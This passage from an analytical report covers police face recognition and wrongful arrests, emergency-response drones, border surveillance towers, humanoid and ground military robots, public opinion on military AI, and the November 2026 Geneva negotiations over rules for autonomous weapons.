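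The software returned a lookalike, as any search of a large database sometimes will. Police then failed to corroborate the match. In the line-up, the contractor was comparing the same video with a photograph that software had selected because it resembled that video, so the result was not independent evidence. Police could have checked where Williams was on the day of the theft before they arrested him. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit paid $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer make arrests based on a face search alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one without other evidence. By January 2025 the Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests after face matches in the United States. Campaigners in Britain also cite a man whom police wrongly arrested after a match, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

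Live systems can fail at the same step. In February 2024 the Met's cameras misidentified Shaun Thompson, a London community worker. Officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he showed them several identity documents. The documents were independent evidence that should have ended the stop, but the officers gave more weight to the alert.

In November 2026 the Met began a trial of a newer use of face recognition, in which 100 officers carry handheld devices, according to Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group that objects to scans without consent. An officer picks the person first, and the software then suggests a name. This removes the automated choice of whom to look at, but any bias in whom officers stop carries over to whom they scan.

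### Arrests and the cost to everyone else

The Met says that live face recognition led to the arrest of more than 2,100 people from the start of 2024 to the spring of 2026, and that police charged or cautioned more than 1,400 of them. More than 100 of those arrested were sex offenders. This is substantial evidence that the cameras find people the police want. It is harder to tell how many of these people the police would have found without the cameras, or how much longer it would have taken.

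The claim that the cameras reduce crime is weaker. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that crime in the pilot area in Croydon fell by 10.5% compared with a year earlier. If the 173 arrests came at one every 35 minutes, the cameras ran for about 100 hours in six months, or about four hours a week. They could conceivably deter offenders even when off, but without a comparison with similar areas that had no cameras, the fall may have other causes.

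Civil liberties groups object mainly to police scanning the faces of people they are not looking for. The Met scanned more than 3,000 faces for each arrest in the year to September 2025. Big Brother Watch (2025) warned that this risks making London "feel like an open prison". The group's concern would apply even to a system that made no mistakes, since it could identify everyone at a protest. The police answer that they put up signs and that about 80% of Londoners support the cameras. Majority support is a reason to allow the technology, but it does little to protect a minority that is subject to most of the false alerts.

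The balance between these interests depends in large part on who is on the watchlist. At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2026, police used the cameras to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The other 79 were correct matches, so they do not appear in any error rate, but police found no breach that justified arresting them. Some people will think those stops worthwhile at a crowded event. The stops resulted from a policy choice about whom to put on the list, which better software would not change.

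### Drones that answer emergency calls

Police in Chula Vista, California, began sending drones to emergency calls in 2018, and many other American forces have since done the same. When a call comes in, for example about a man with a gun, a trained pilot at the station decides whether to launch a drone. With newer drones kept in rooftop boxes, the pilot can choose an address, and the software opens the box and flies the drone along a route, avoiding obstacles. The software can also keep the camera on a person or car that the pilot has marked, much as a strike drone follows a vehicle, and it is usually set to fly the drone home if the battery runs low or the link fails. The pilot interprets the video and tells the officers on their way what to expect, and those officers decide whether to stop or arrest anyone.

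A drone flying at 60 km/h covers three kilometres in three minutes, regardless of traffic. Chula Vista's police report that their drones typically arrive within a few minutes, often before a patrol car, and that drone pilots have made thousands of patrol visits unnecessary. In one case they describe, a caller reported a man waving a gun, and the drone's camera showed that he was holding a cigarette lighter. Learning this early is useful because officers who expect a gun may shoot. But these are the department's own figures, and there seems to be no controlled study of whether such drones reduce injuries, crime or unnecessary arrests. The reported times also measure only when the drone arrives, and help may come later.

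The most detailed outside analysis is a 2024 investigation by the magazine WIRED, which used records of nearly 10,000 Chula Vista flights. For about one flight in ten, reporters could not find a clearly stated purpose connected to an emergency call. Drones flew over people in poorer neighbourhoods more often. This may be because more calls come from those neighbourhoods, but a drone can film everyone it passes on the way to a call.

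Software can also prompt police to launch a drone. New York's police announced in November 2024 that they would send drones to alerts from ShotSpotter, a network of microphones used to detect gunfire. The city's comptroller had found in an audit that June that only 8 to 20% of alerts in the sampled months were confirmed as shootings. Some of the rest may have been real shots that left no trace. Sending a drone to check such unreliable alerts is fairly cheap, and safer than sending armed officers who expect a gunman. It also means that noise in a street may bring a police camera there even if nobody has called the police.

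The Metropolitan Police is testing drones in central London that are meant to reach incidents and stream video before officers arrive. Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) reports that the force's commissioner plans to extend the use of both drones and face recognition. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner expects police to build face recognition into drones and body-worn cameras (*Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response*, 2026). A drone sent to one emergency could then check everyone on its route against a watchlist.

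### Towers on the US–Mexico border

US Customs and Border Protection uses several generations of surveillance towers. With the older ones, agents search the camera feeds for people themselves. The newer autonomous towers, most of them made by Anduril, automate much of this work. A radar detects movement, the software points a camera at it, and a detector labels the object as a person, a vehicle or an animal. If the object seems likely to interest agents, the software marks it on a map on their screens and keeps tracking it. Agents look at the picture, decide whether to send anyone, and question or arrest people on the ground.

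The tower finds and tracks people automatically, but agents still have to establish whether each person is a migrant, a smuggler, a rancher or a hiker. The agency benefits because one agent can monitor the output of many towers. Anduril said in September 2024 that it had installed its 300th tower.

Auditors have struggled to establish how much surveillance technology helps. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2017 that the Border Patrol's records of which equipment had assisted in an arrest were unreliable. Some agents in the Rio Grande Valley had credited a type of tower that did not exist in their sector. In 2021 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the agency had deployed only about 28% of the surveillance and tunnel-detection technology it had planned, despite more than $700 million in funding since 2017. According to a memo that NBC News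 obtained in October 2024, about 150 of the 500 cameras in the main older network were not working. These findings mostly concern record-keeping, procurement and repairs. None includes a false-alarm rate for the newer towers' detectors, which an outsider would need to judge how well the detectors classify people.

A tower can do harm even when its detector works perfectly. Geographers led by Samuel Chambers mapped the area visible from an earlier generation of towers in southern Arizona and compared it with migrants' likely routes and the places where searchers found human remains. After the towers went up, the locations of remains shifted towards routes outside the towers' view, across more difficult ground. The towers plausibly pushed migrants onto these routes, because people who want to avoid cameras have to go where there are none. But the study shows only a correlation, and walls, patrols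 and smugglers' choices also affect where people walk. The agency says that its technology also helps agents find and rescue migrants in distress. Both effects can be real, but a count of rescues leaves out people who died beyond the cameras' range.

### What the law allows

The EU's AI Act has the most specific restrictions. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live remote face recognition in public places, with exceptions for three purposes:

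- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or a real threat of a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in one of the serious crimes that the act lists, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even then, the member state must have passed a law allowing the use, and a court or independent authority must authorise it. In an emergency, police may begin without authorisation if they apply for it within 24 hours. They may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on the match alone. The act regulates retrospective searches less strictly, although the Williams case suggests that they can be at least as dangerous for the person matched.

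London's practice would be hard to fit within these exceptions. Scanning a carnival crowd to check that registered sex offenders are obeying their conditions matches none of the three purposes. But the act does not bind police in Britain, which has left the EU.

The act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, so the act applies when a police force uses a camera system that an army also uses. If a soldier used the same software to choose a target, the law of war would apply but the act would not.

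Britain has no dedicated statute on face recognition, so police rely on their general powers, along with human rights, equality and data protection law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because its policy left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. Thompson and the director of Big Brother Watch later challenged the Met's policy, and lost in 2026. The court did not have to decide whether the cameras are worth having, and held that the policy had clear enough safeguards to comply with human rights law.

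On 4 November 2026 the government promised a law that would let police use face recognition only where they believe wanted people could be present. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) says the framework will also cover other public bodies. The biometrics commissioner welcomed the plan but pointed out that it does not define necessity or proportionality. The bill had not reached Parliament by mid-November. The Metropolitan Police is already extending its fixed cameras to the West End and Soho, which critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) call "rushing ahead" without regulation. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), which opened on 25 November, will examine whether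 such technologies deliver the benefits police expect.

The United States has no general federal law on police face recognition. By the end of 2024, fifteen states had laws limiting it, some of which allow its use only with a warrant or for serious crimes, and cities such as San Francisco have barred their own agencies from using it. Legal protection for someone who is wrongly matched therefore depends heavily on where the police force is. Federal aviation rules for drones mainly address safety, and police forces have needed special permission to fly them beyond the pilot's sight. Privacy limits come largely from the courts. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against a Baltimore programme that had filmed most of the city from aircraft and let police retrace people's movements. A short drone flight to a single emergency call is much easier to defend legally than that kind of surveillance.

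Congress has encouraged automation on the border. A 2025 spending law provided about $6.2 billion for border technology and barred the agency from using the money for towers it had not tested and accepted as having "autonomous" capabilities, which the law defines as using sensors and AI to identify things that staff would otherwise have to identify themselves. The law does not set a maximum false-alarm rate.

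### Shared suppliers and shared software

Police and military systems share several suppliers. Anduril makes both border towers and Altius attack drones, and its Lattice software can connect both. Palantir, which supplies the Pentagon's Maven system, has also piloted its Foundry data platform at the Met. Adshead (2026), in *Met Palantir pilot*, found gaps in the force's assessment of the pilot's effects on privacy and staff. The American company Skydio sells drones to both the US Army and police forces.

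Armies and police both use face recognition. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) tested an algorithm from the Israeli company Corsight for British police use. The New York Times reported in March 2024 that Israeli forces had used Corsight's technology to identify people in Gaza, and that it had wrongly flagged some civilians as wanted Hamas members. Soldiers detained the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha at a checkpoint after the system flagged him, and he said they beat him before releasing him two days later. A British officer who receives a false alert can ask for a name and let the person go, and the law gives that person a way to complain. Abu Toha had much less protection, even though the type of software was the same.

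The shared parts mostly find, identify and follow people. The police drones and border towers described here carry no weapons, and a supplier's military contracts do not make its cameras weapons. But the shared parts make it easier for an organisation to add another step later, because a drone that can already follow a marked person needs no new tracking software to follow that person for a different purpose. Data can also move between uses. A face template that police collect to enforce a court order would work equally well in a military search, as Israel's use of surveillance records to build target lists in Gaza suggests. Limits on keeping and sharing data therefore matter as much as limits on the cameras.

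## Humanoid robots in military trials

By early December 2026 there was no public evidence that any army had used a humanoid robot in combat. The best-known military humanoid is the Phantom, made by Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco start-up that employs President Trump's son Eric as chief strategy adviser. Armed ground vehicles and four-legged robots are at a much later stage of development, so they better show what changes when a weapon can move on the ground.

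### What Foundation has built

Foundation pitched its robots for factories and warehouses before it turned to defence in 2025. Its first model, the Phantom MK-1, weighs about 80 kg. The Phantom MK-II, presented in November 2026, is 183 cm tall and weighs about 88 kg. According to the Russian technology site SecurityLab, the company claims that the MK-II can carry up to 90 kg close to its body, compared with 23 to 27 kg for the older model, and run for four to six hours on a battery, or less with a full load. Foundation designed it to address problems found in field tests of the MK-1, which had too little endurance, carried too little and coped badly with weather. The designers also worked on the robot's joints and on how it gets up after a fall. No independent test has confirmed that the MK-II can carry its maximum load in bad conditions.

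Foundation told Time magazine that it had sent two Phantom MK-1 robots to Ukraine in February 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Receives Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots for Testing*. By June its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, was describing completed trials. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots* summarises a CNBC report that the robots mainly did supply work in dangerous areas, with help from the US government and Ukrainian officials. RBC-Ukraine's *Robots in real war* (2026) repeated the story and mentioned "serious technical limitations".

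Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026) contradicts Foundation's account of trials in Ukraine. Craig Smith, a journalist who accompanied the team, said the robots never crossed the border. Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology organisation, confirmed that no demonstrations took place. Foundation's co-founder Mike LeBlanc wrote that he "didn't mean to suggest we'd actually delivered a demo." LeBlanc is now suing the company, so he is not a neutral witness, but Smith and Brave1 agree with him. The earlier reports all relied on the company, so their agreement adds little evidence. The trials probably did not happen as Foundation described them.

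Outsiders have seen the MK-1 perform simpler tasks. In EY's *Humanoid robots going to war?*, a visitor to the company describes making the robot walk, punch and fall over remotely with a virtual reality headset. During another visit, in July 2026, the MK-1 tried to load mortar shells and had not finished after 15 minutes.

| Subject | Claim | What others found |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in Ukraine | Two robots did supply work there | Neither robot crossed the border |
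| Pentagon money | $24 million | Four contracts worth $3.22 million, which a subsidiary holds |
| Loading mortar shells | A task the company demonstrates | Unfinished after 15 minutes |
| MK-II endurance and load | Four to six hours, up to 90 kg | No independent test |
| Production in 2027 | From several thousand robots to 50,000 | An order for parts under a 100-robot plan |
| Price | Eventually under $20,000 | About $22,000 per robot for one supplier's parts |

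The $24 million figure spread widely after a Fox Business presenter announced it in April. Federal spending records show no such contract with Foundation. IHMC, the research partner of Foundation's subsidiary, had won its own award a year earlier, which may explain the confusion.

Foundation's production targets have varied by a factor of ten. The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son* gives a target of 50,000 robots by 2027, and Humanoid.guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles* gives at least 40,000 a year by the end of 2027. The company's more recent figure is about 5,000 in 2027, according to Focal News' *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* (2026). There seems to be no public count of how many it has built, but a South Korean manufacturer is suing over a $2.2 million order for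 components that was part of a plan to build 100 robots. If that order covered all 100, this supplier's parts alone cost $22,000 per robot, more than Foundation hopes to charge for one. The company says it has since halved the cost of parts and materials.

Even the lower target looks doubtful. *Exclusive-South Korean firm plans $150 million lifeline for Eric Trump-backed robot maker* (Jeans, 2026) reports that Foundation stopped paying its employees in the autumn. The company was counting on an investment from a South Korean conglomerate, which had confirmed only that it was considering one.

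### Official interest and Chinese humanoids

Government interest in military humanoids has exceeded purchases. Pathak told Fox News that Foundation was talking to almost every US national security body and had demonstrated the Phantom to Department of Homeland Security officials for use in border patrols. The department said it had no pilot programs or active prime contracts with the company (Fox News, *Humanoid robots pitched to DHS for southern border surveillance*, 2026).

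Ukraine has the most ambitious timetable. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov aims to have roughly human-shaped robots at the front by spring 2027 and to mount an attack without infantry by that autumn, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots*. Amir (2026), in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, expects simpler wheeled machines to prevail for now because they are cheaper to build in large numbers.

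China makes many of the world's humanoids, but there is no good public evidence that its army has any in service. Unitree launched its G1 in 2024 as a civilian product priced at about $16,000. In November 2025 UBTech won a contract worth about $37 million to supply humanoids for border crossings in Guangxi, where they were to guide travellers and help with inspections and logistics. The army's newspaper, PLA Daily, warned that year that military humanoids could kill indiscriminately, and called for research into the law and ethics of using them.

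Footage of a humanoid robot firing a gun is weak evidence that an army is about to use such robots. In 2017 Russian officials released video of a humanoid called FEDOR firing pistols. Russia sent it to the International Space Station in 2019, and it does not seem to have fought anywhere since.

### Armed vehicles and robot dogs

Non-humanoid ground robots are already common in Ukraine. They completed 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 (about 800 a day) in August, according to defence ministry figures in Nexithon Technologies' *Ground Robots Ran 112,000 Missions This Year* (2026). Ukraine contracted 22,000 of these vehicles in 2026. The American army was still testing prototypes from six companies for a similar supply role.

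Most of the robots carry ammunition, food, water or wounded soldiers, but some carry weapons. In December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with ground robots and drones and no infantry. Ukraine's Third Army Corps later said that one robot with a machine gun had held a position for about six weeks, with soldiers servicing it every couple of days. People operated these machines remotely. Such robots are attractive because soldiers are scarce. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that in some sectors no more than 12 fighters hold five to ten kilometres of front.

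When Russia tested its Uran-9, a remotely controlled tracked vehicle with a 30 mm cannon, in Syria in 2018, operators reportedly lost contact with it 17 times for about a minute and twice for about an hour and a half. Buildings and hills block radio signals to a low vehicle even more easily than to a drone, so designers have much the same reason to give tracked and legged robots more autonomy as they have with drones.

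Four-legged robots, or robot dogs, fall between a vehicle and a humanoid. They can climb stairs and cross rubble, and are much more stable than a machine on two legs. The American company Ghost Robotics showed one with a rifle at a trade fair in 2021. In 2024 the US Army tested another in Saudi Arabia with a gun turret that used AI to help aim at drones. Chinese soldiers brought a robot dog with an automatic rifle to an exercise in Cambodia the same year, and their army sought bids for robot dogs that could scout in packs. These are mostly demonstrations and tests, and there is little public evidence that armed robot dogs have fought in a war.

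### A humanoid beside a drone and a targeting platform

The humanoid compares badly on nearly every measure that would make a weapon dangerous at scale.

| Measure | Phantom humanoid | Small strike drone with guidance | Maven Smart System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Eventual target under $20,000 | Roughly $500 | Contract ceiling of about $1.3 billion |
| Numbers | None known in military service | Tens of thousands a month from one supplier's modules | One platform, over 20,000 users in 2025 |
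| Speed | Walking pace | About 80 km/h | Helped plan a strike every 86 seconds on the first day in Iran |
| Reach | 10 to 15 km and back, at best | About 10 km from the pilot | A whole theatre of war |
| Choice of target | Left to a person | Person chooses, software follows | Software recommends, person approves |

The humanoid's reach is calculated from a walking speed of 5 km/h and the battery life its maker claims, assuming easy ground and a working radio link. The comparison with Maven is loose because Maven is a planning system that depends on separate weapons to strike. Maven can affect so many targets because a command can use it to direct every missile and aircraft the command already has.

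Of the systems in this report, the humanoid's software contributes least to choosing targets. Foundation says a new AI system lets the MK-II learn some tasks from 60 human demonstrations, but learning a task such as loading a shell does not teach the robot whom to fire at. The company would consider arming its robots if the US military asked, and says a person should make the final decision to use force. This is only a promise about a future product, but if kept, it would make an armed Phantom less autonomous than the Russian Molniya drone, which reportedly looked for its own target at a petrol station.

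### How far body shape matters

Suppose an army writes a rule to fire when a detector gives an "armed person" label a score above 0.9 and no operator objects within five seconds. Engineers could put this rule in a humanoid, a tracked vehicle or a quadcopter. Whether the machine was called a robot soldier or a drone, its software would choose the target, and the shot would go ahead if the operator wasn't paying attention.

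Software also spreads faster than humanoid robots. Building each additional humanoid takes metal, motors and workers, but a developer can copy a new detector to thousands of existing drones at almost no cost. Every copy has the same faults, so an update that makes the detector worse at distinguishing a stretcher from a rocket launcher can make all the drones that install it more dangerous to medics on the same day.

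A detector does not work equally well on every type of robot. If developers trained it on pictures taken from 100 metres up, it will do badly at eye level until they retrain it. A humanoid also shakes its camera and gun as it walks. The type of robot affects how many people the software examines, and therefore how many false alarms it produces. If the detector wrongly labels one in every 1,000 unarmed people (an invented rate), a drone that scans 2,000 unarmed people an hour would produce two false alarms an hour on average, while a humanoid that scans 50 an hour would produce one every 20 hours.

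Human shape could still matter because of where those 50 people are. According to dev.ua, Foundation's developers think humanoids could be useful in bunkers and other closed spaces, and with equipment designed for people. They hope a robot will eventually handle any weapon a person can. A machine that can open doors, climb ladders and drive an ordinary lorry could apply a bad firing rule inside a home or a hospital ward, which most vehicles can't enter. Small drones can fly through a window, but they can't open a locked door or stay in a corridor all night.

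For many tasks, though, an army could use a simpler machine. Scott Patterson, a former US Marine who runs a robotics company, watched the video of the Phantom loading a mortar and said the job called for an automatic turret, not a humanoid. A purpose-built machine will usually be cheaper and more reliable when an army can redesign the equipment around it. A humanoid makes the most sense in places that nobody can redesign, such as an enemy's building.

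The case for humanoid robots is stronger in detention and close policing, where a robot with hands could search someone, hold their arm or handcuff them. This would require tactical decisions that a strike drone never makes, such as how hard to grip, whether a person is resisting or panicking, and when to let go. Errors could injure many people without a shot being fired. However, other machines already do part of this work. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots, then followed a drone to Ukrainian lines, where people took them prisoner. In 2016 an officer in Dallas decided to kill a gunman with explosives, which police delivered on a wheeled, remotely controlled bomb-disposal robot.

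Humanoids may also improve quickly. The fastest robot in Beijing's first half-marathon for humanoids, in April 2025, took 2 hours 40 minutes and needed several battery changes. A year later the winner took about 50 minutes, faster than any human has run the distance. But running on a prepared road is easier than handling a weapon in a ruined house. Giuseppe Loianno, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Focal News that the technology was a decade or more behind what the market expected. Forecasts like this have often been too cautious in AI, and the improvement in race times is a reason to doubt this one. Even if humanoids could fight by 2030, they would probably use detectors and firing rules that armies had first tried in drones.

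### What people in nine countries accept

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested whether the idea of "killer robots" shapes opinion about military AI in general. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online for the study in January 2026, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate).

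| Role of the AI | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Supports decisions | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies possible targets for air strikes |
| Advises a person during combat | Recommends evacuation routes | Suggests ways to attack |
| Acts by itself | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units |

In every country, people rated the three non-lethal uses higher on average than the three lethal ones. The gap was larger in Europe than in China and Taiwan. Among the lethal uses, support fell as automation increased, and the system that destroys enemy units by itself was rated lowest in every country. The drop in support from advice to independent action was larger for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones. Even so, the autonomous lethal system's average rating was below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United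 Kingdom (3.89).

The best predictor of support for military AI was the belief that AI is good for society. Each additional point on the scale for this belief went with 0.45 points more support, after adjustment for other attitudes, age, sex and education. Each additional point of willingness to use military force went with 0.17 points more. Moral opposition to machines that decide who lives and dies was almost unrelated to support across the six uses, but it predicted lower support for the autonomous lethal system. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may want their own country to have a dangerous technology that its enemies are developing.

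The survey used only one example for each combination of lethality and automation, so some of the differences in ratings may reflect the tasks themselves. Evacuation routes and jamming drones, for instance, differ in more than how much the software decides. The autonomous lethal example is a defence system, and people might have rated an attacking one lower. The survey left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have had closer experience of these weapons.

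Respondents were more willing to let AI identify targets for air strikes than to let it destroy enemy units by itself. They answered the month before the strike on the school in Minab, so their answers cannot show whether the strike changed anyone's mind.

### Whether the image of the robot soldier misleads people

The evidence that humanoid imagery distorts public attention is thin. None of the survey's six examples describes a humanoid, so it can't show whether people would worry more about the same firing rule in a human-shaped robot. The closest evidence is a 2018 study in which the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter reported that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. This correlation doesn't show that the films caused the opposition, or that they made people worry about the wrong kind of weapon. Campaigners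 have also used imagery without humanoids. *Slaughterbots*, a well-known 2017 film that called for a ban, shows swarms of palm-sized drones.

There are a few suggestive examples of official attention to humanoids. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and risks that uses AI to write summaries of news reports. OECD's *Deployment of AI-Powered Humanoid Soldier Robots in Ukraine* (2026) records the delivery of the two Phantoms as fact, and OECD's *Pentagon Awards $24M Contract for AI-Enabled Humanoid Military Robots* (2026) records the disputed contract as fact too. The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's entries as its official views. The entries show how easily a start-up's claims can enter a public record of AI risks, but two entries cannot show that humanoids draw official attention away from drones or targeting software. Some of the political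 attention to Foundation also has little to do with its robots being humanoid. Senator Elizabeth Warren called its reported contracts "corruption in plain sight" because of the company's connection to the president's son.

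## What the rules on autonomous weapons cover after November 2026

No treaty bans autonomous weapons as a class. An army that uses one must follow the same law of war as an army that uses rifles. That law applies whether the software runs in a humanoid, a drone or a planning platform, because it regulates attacks and the people who order them. States have discussed since 2014 whether autonomous weapons need their own rules. In November 2026 they agreed to write a document on the subject, but they did not agree on whether it would be legally binding.

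### What the law of war asks of a decision loop

Four existing rules matter most:

- Armies may direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives (distinction), so a detector and its threshold have to separate these from civilians in the conditions of the actual attack.
- Armies may not attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality), so someone has to weigh the two, even if software estimates how many people are in a building.
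- Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must call off the attack if it turns out to be civilian (precautions), so staff have to check old records and, where they can, keep a way to stop the loop.
- States must determine before they adopt a new weapon whether its use would be unlawful (weapons review), so engineers have to show how a trained model behaves, and arguably show it again after a major update.

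The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out all four. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it, but the United States and Israel are not. The United States and Israel do accept much of the law on attacks as customary law, and the Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own policy.

None of these rules requires a person to approve each shot. The United States holds that legal duties rest on people, who can meet them before launch by carefully choosing the place, time and type of target. This is convincing for a weapon searching an empty stretch of sea for warships, but much less so for one searching a city. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that people cannot meet these duties with a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict. Much of the argument over a new treaty is about this disagreement.

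### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Directive 3000.09, the source of the most widely cited definition of an autonomous weapon, does not ban such weapons. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, but the directive does not specify what level is appropriate. Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or break off or ask the operator for more instructions. A drone that searches for any target until its fuel runs out would have trouble meeting that requirement.

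Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, with the research chief at the first review and the acquisition chief at the second. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need. Four kinds of weapon are exempt from them:

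- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend a staffed base, ship or vehicle against sudden or mass attacks, if they target objects and not people
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, with the same limit on targets
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

The second exemption seems to cover air defences like Patriot in automatic mode, although among supervised weapons they have the best-documented record of killing friendly crews.

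A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must meet one further condition to be exempt: if it loses its link, it must not select a target that an operator has not already chosen. This limits fallback rules and would rule out the search that Russian drones reportedly make when jamming cuts them off.

Software that only recommends targets falls outside the directive, which covers only weapon systems. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as a weapon together with the equipment it needs, which might include the software that finds its targets. Even if a targeting platform and a missile counted as one weapon system, a person would still select the target, so the combination would be semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review.

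The 2023 directive appears to still be in force. President Trump's order of June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update it, but the Pentagon had apparently not published a replacement by early December. The directive is internal policy, so a later defence secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress.

### Who wanted what in Geneva

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. States add a separate protocol to this treaty for each type of weapon. A 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before any army had used them. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision.

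The UN General Assembly can vote, and a large majority of its members support negotiations. On 29 October 2026, 163 states in its disarmament committee backed a resolution urging the convention's parties to move to negotiations, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), published by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and nine states, including China, abstained.

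In a working paper on 4 November, the United States argued that a non-binding document would be best because states could apply it at once and revise it as technology changed. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russian diplomats have argued for years that existing law is enough and that states can keep human control by means other than direct control of the weapon. Israel also considers existing law adequate, has said that autonomy may help armies comply with it, and wants the main military powers to be part of any process.

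China has supported a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but has defined them so narrowly that hardly any weapon an army would want to buy would qualify. One criterion, for instance, is that nobody can stop the weapon once it starts.

On the other side, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for a protocol within a year. They argued that states should settle the remaining questions in negotiations instead of repeating the same discussion. Their supporters include states with advanced weapons. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland wrote a 2025 paper that was also on behalf of France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan. By September 2026, more than 70 states had accepted the experts' draft as a basis for negotiation, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

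### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The review conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda the same day. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the fullest account of what followed behind closed doors. The final document does not name the states that objected, so the details of which states rejected which wording come largely from Løvold's newsletter, which plainly favours a treaty.

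Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number of supporters at 98 by the middle of the conference. By Thursday evening, though, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed on. Someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate".

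On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. During the night the majority made repeated concessions to win over Russia and the United States. They first replaced the protocol with an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, which states would presume to be a protocol, and then dropped that presumption. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposed task for states was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Its head of delegation is said to have had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By 3.30 a.m. both phrases had been removed, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

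Russia was not solely responsible for the result. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, relays a Swiss report that names the United States among the opponents of a mandate for a binding ban. According to Løvold, both countries had been weakening the text since an expert meeting in September.

| Proposal or decision | What states would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
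|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six others | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal with majority support | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of unspecified legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The adopted decision therefore has the majority's deadline and the American number of meeting days. The experts will have 20 days of meetings to write the text, starting on 1 March 2027. They will also recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, according to 日本時事新聞, which cites the final document as adopted and published by the UN. The group also works by consensus, so any state that opposes a binding protocol can block a recommendation for one in 2028.

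The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the new mandate a significant step forward, while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. The mandate is some progress, because in 2023 states asked the experts only for "elements" of an instrument and they have now asked for the instrument itself. But the states that made the earlier text vague will have the same power over the next one.

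### What the agreed elements contain

The conference also endorsed the elements the experts had adopted on 4 September. These elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a weapon that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention and can cause death. They exclude attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out decide the specific target and timing.

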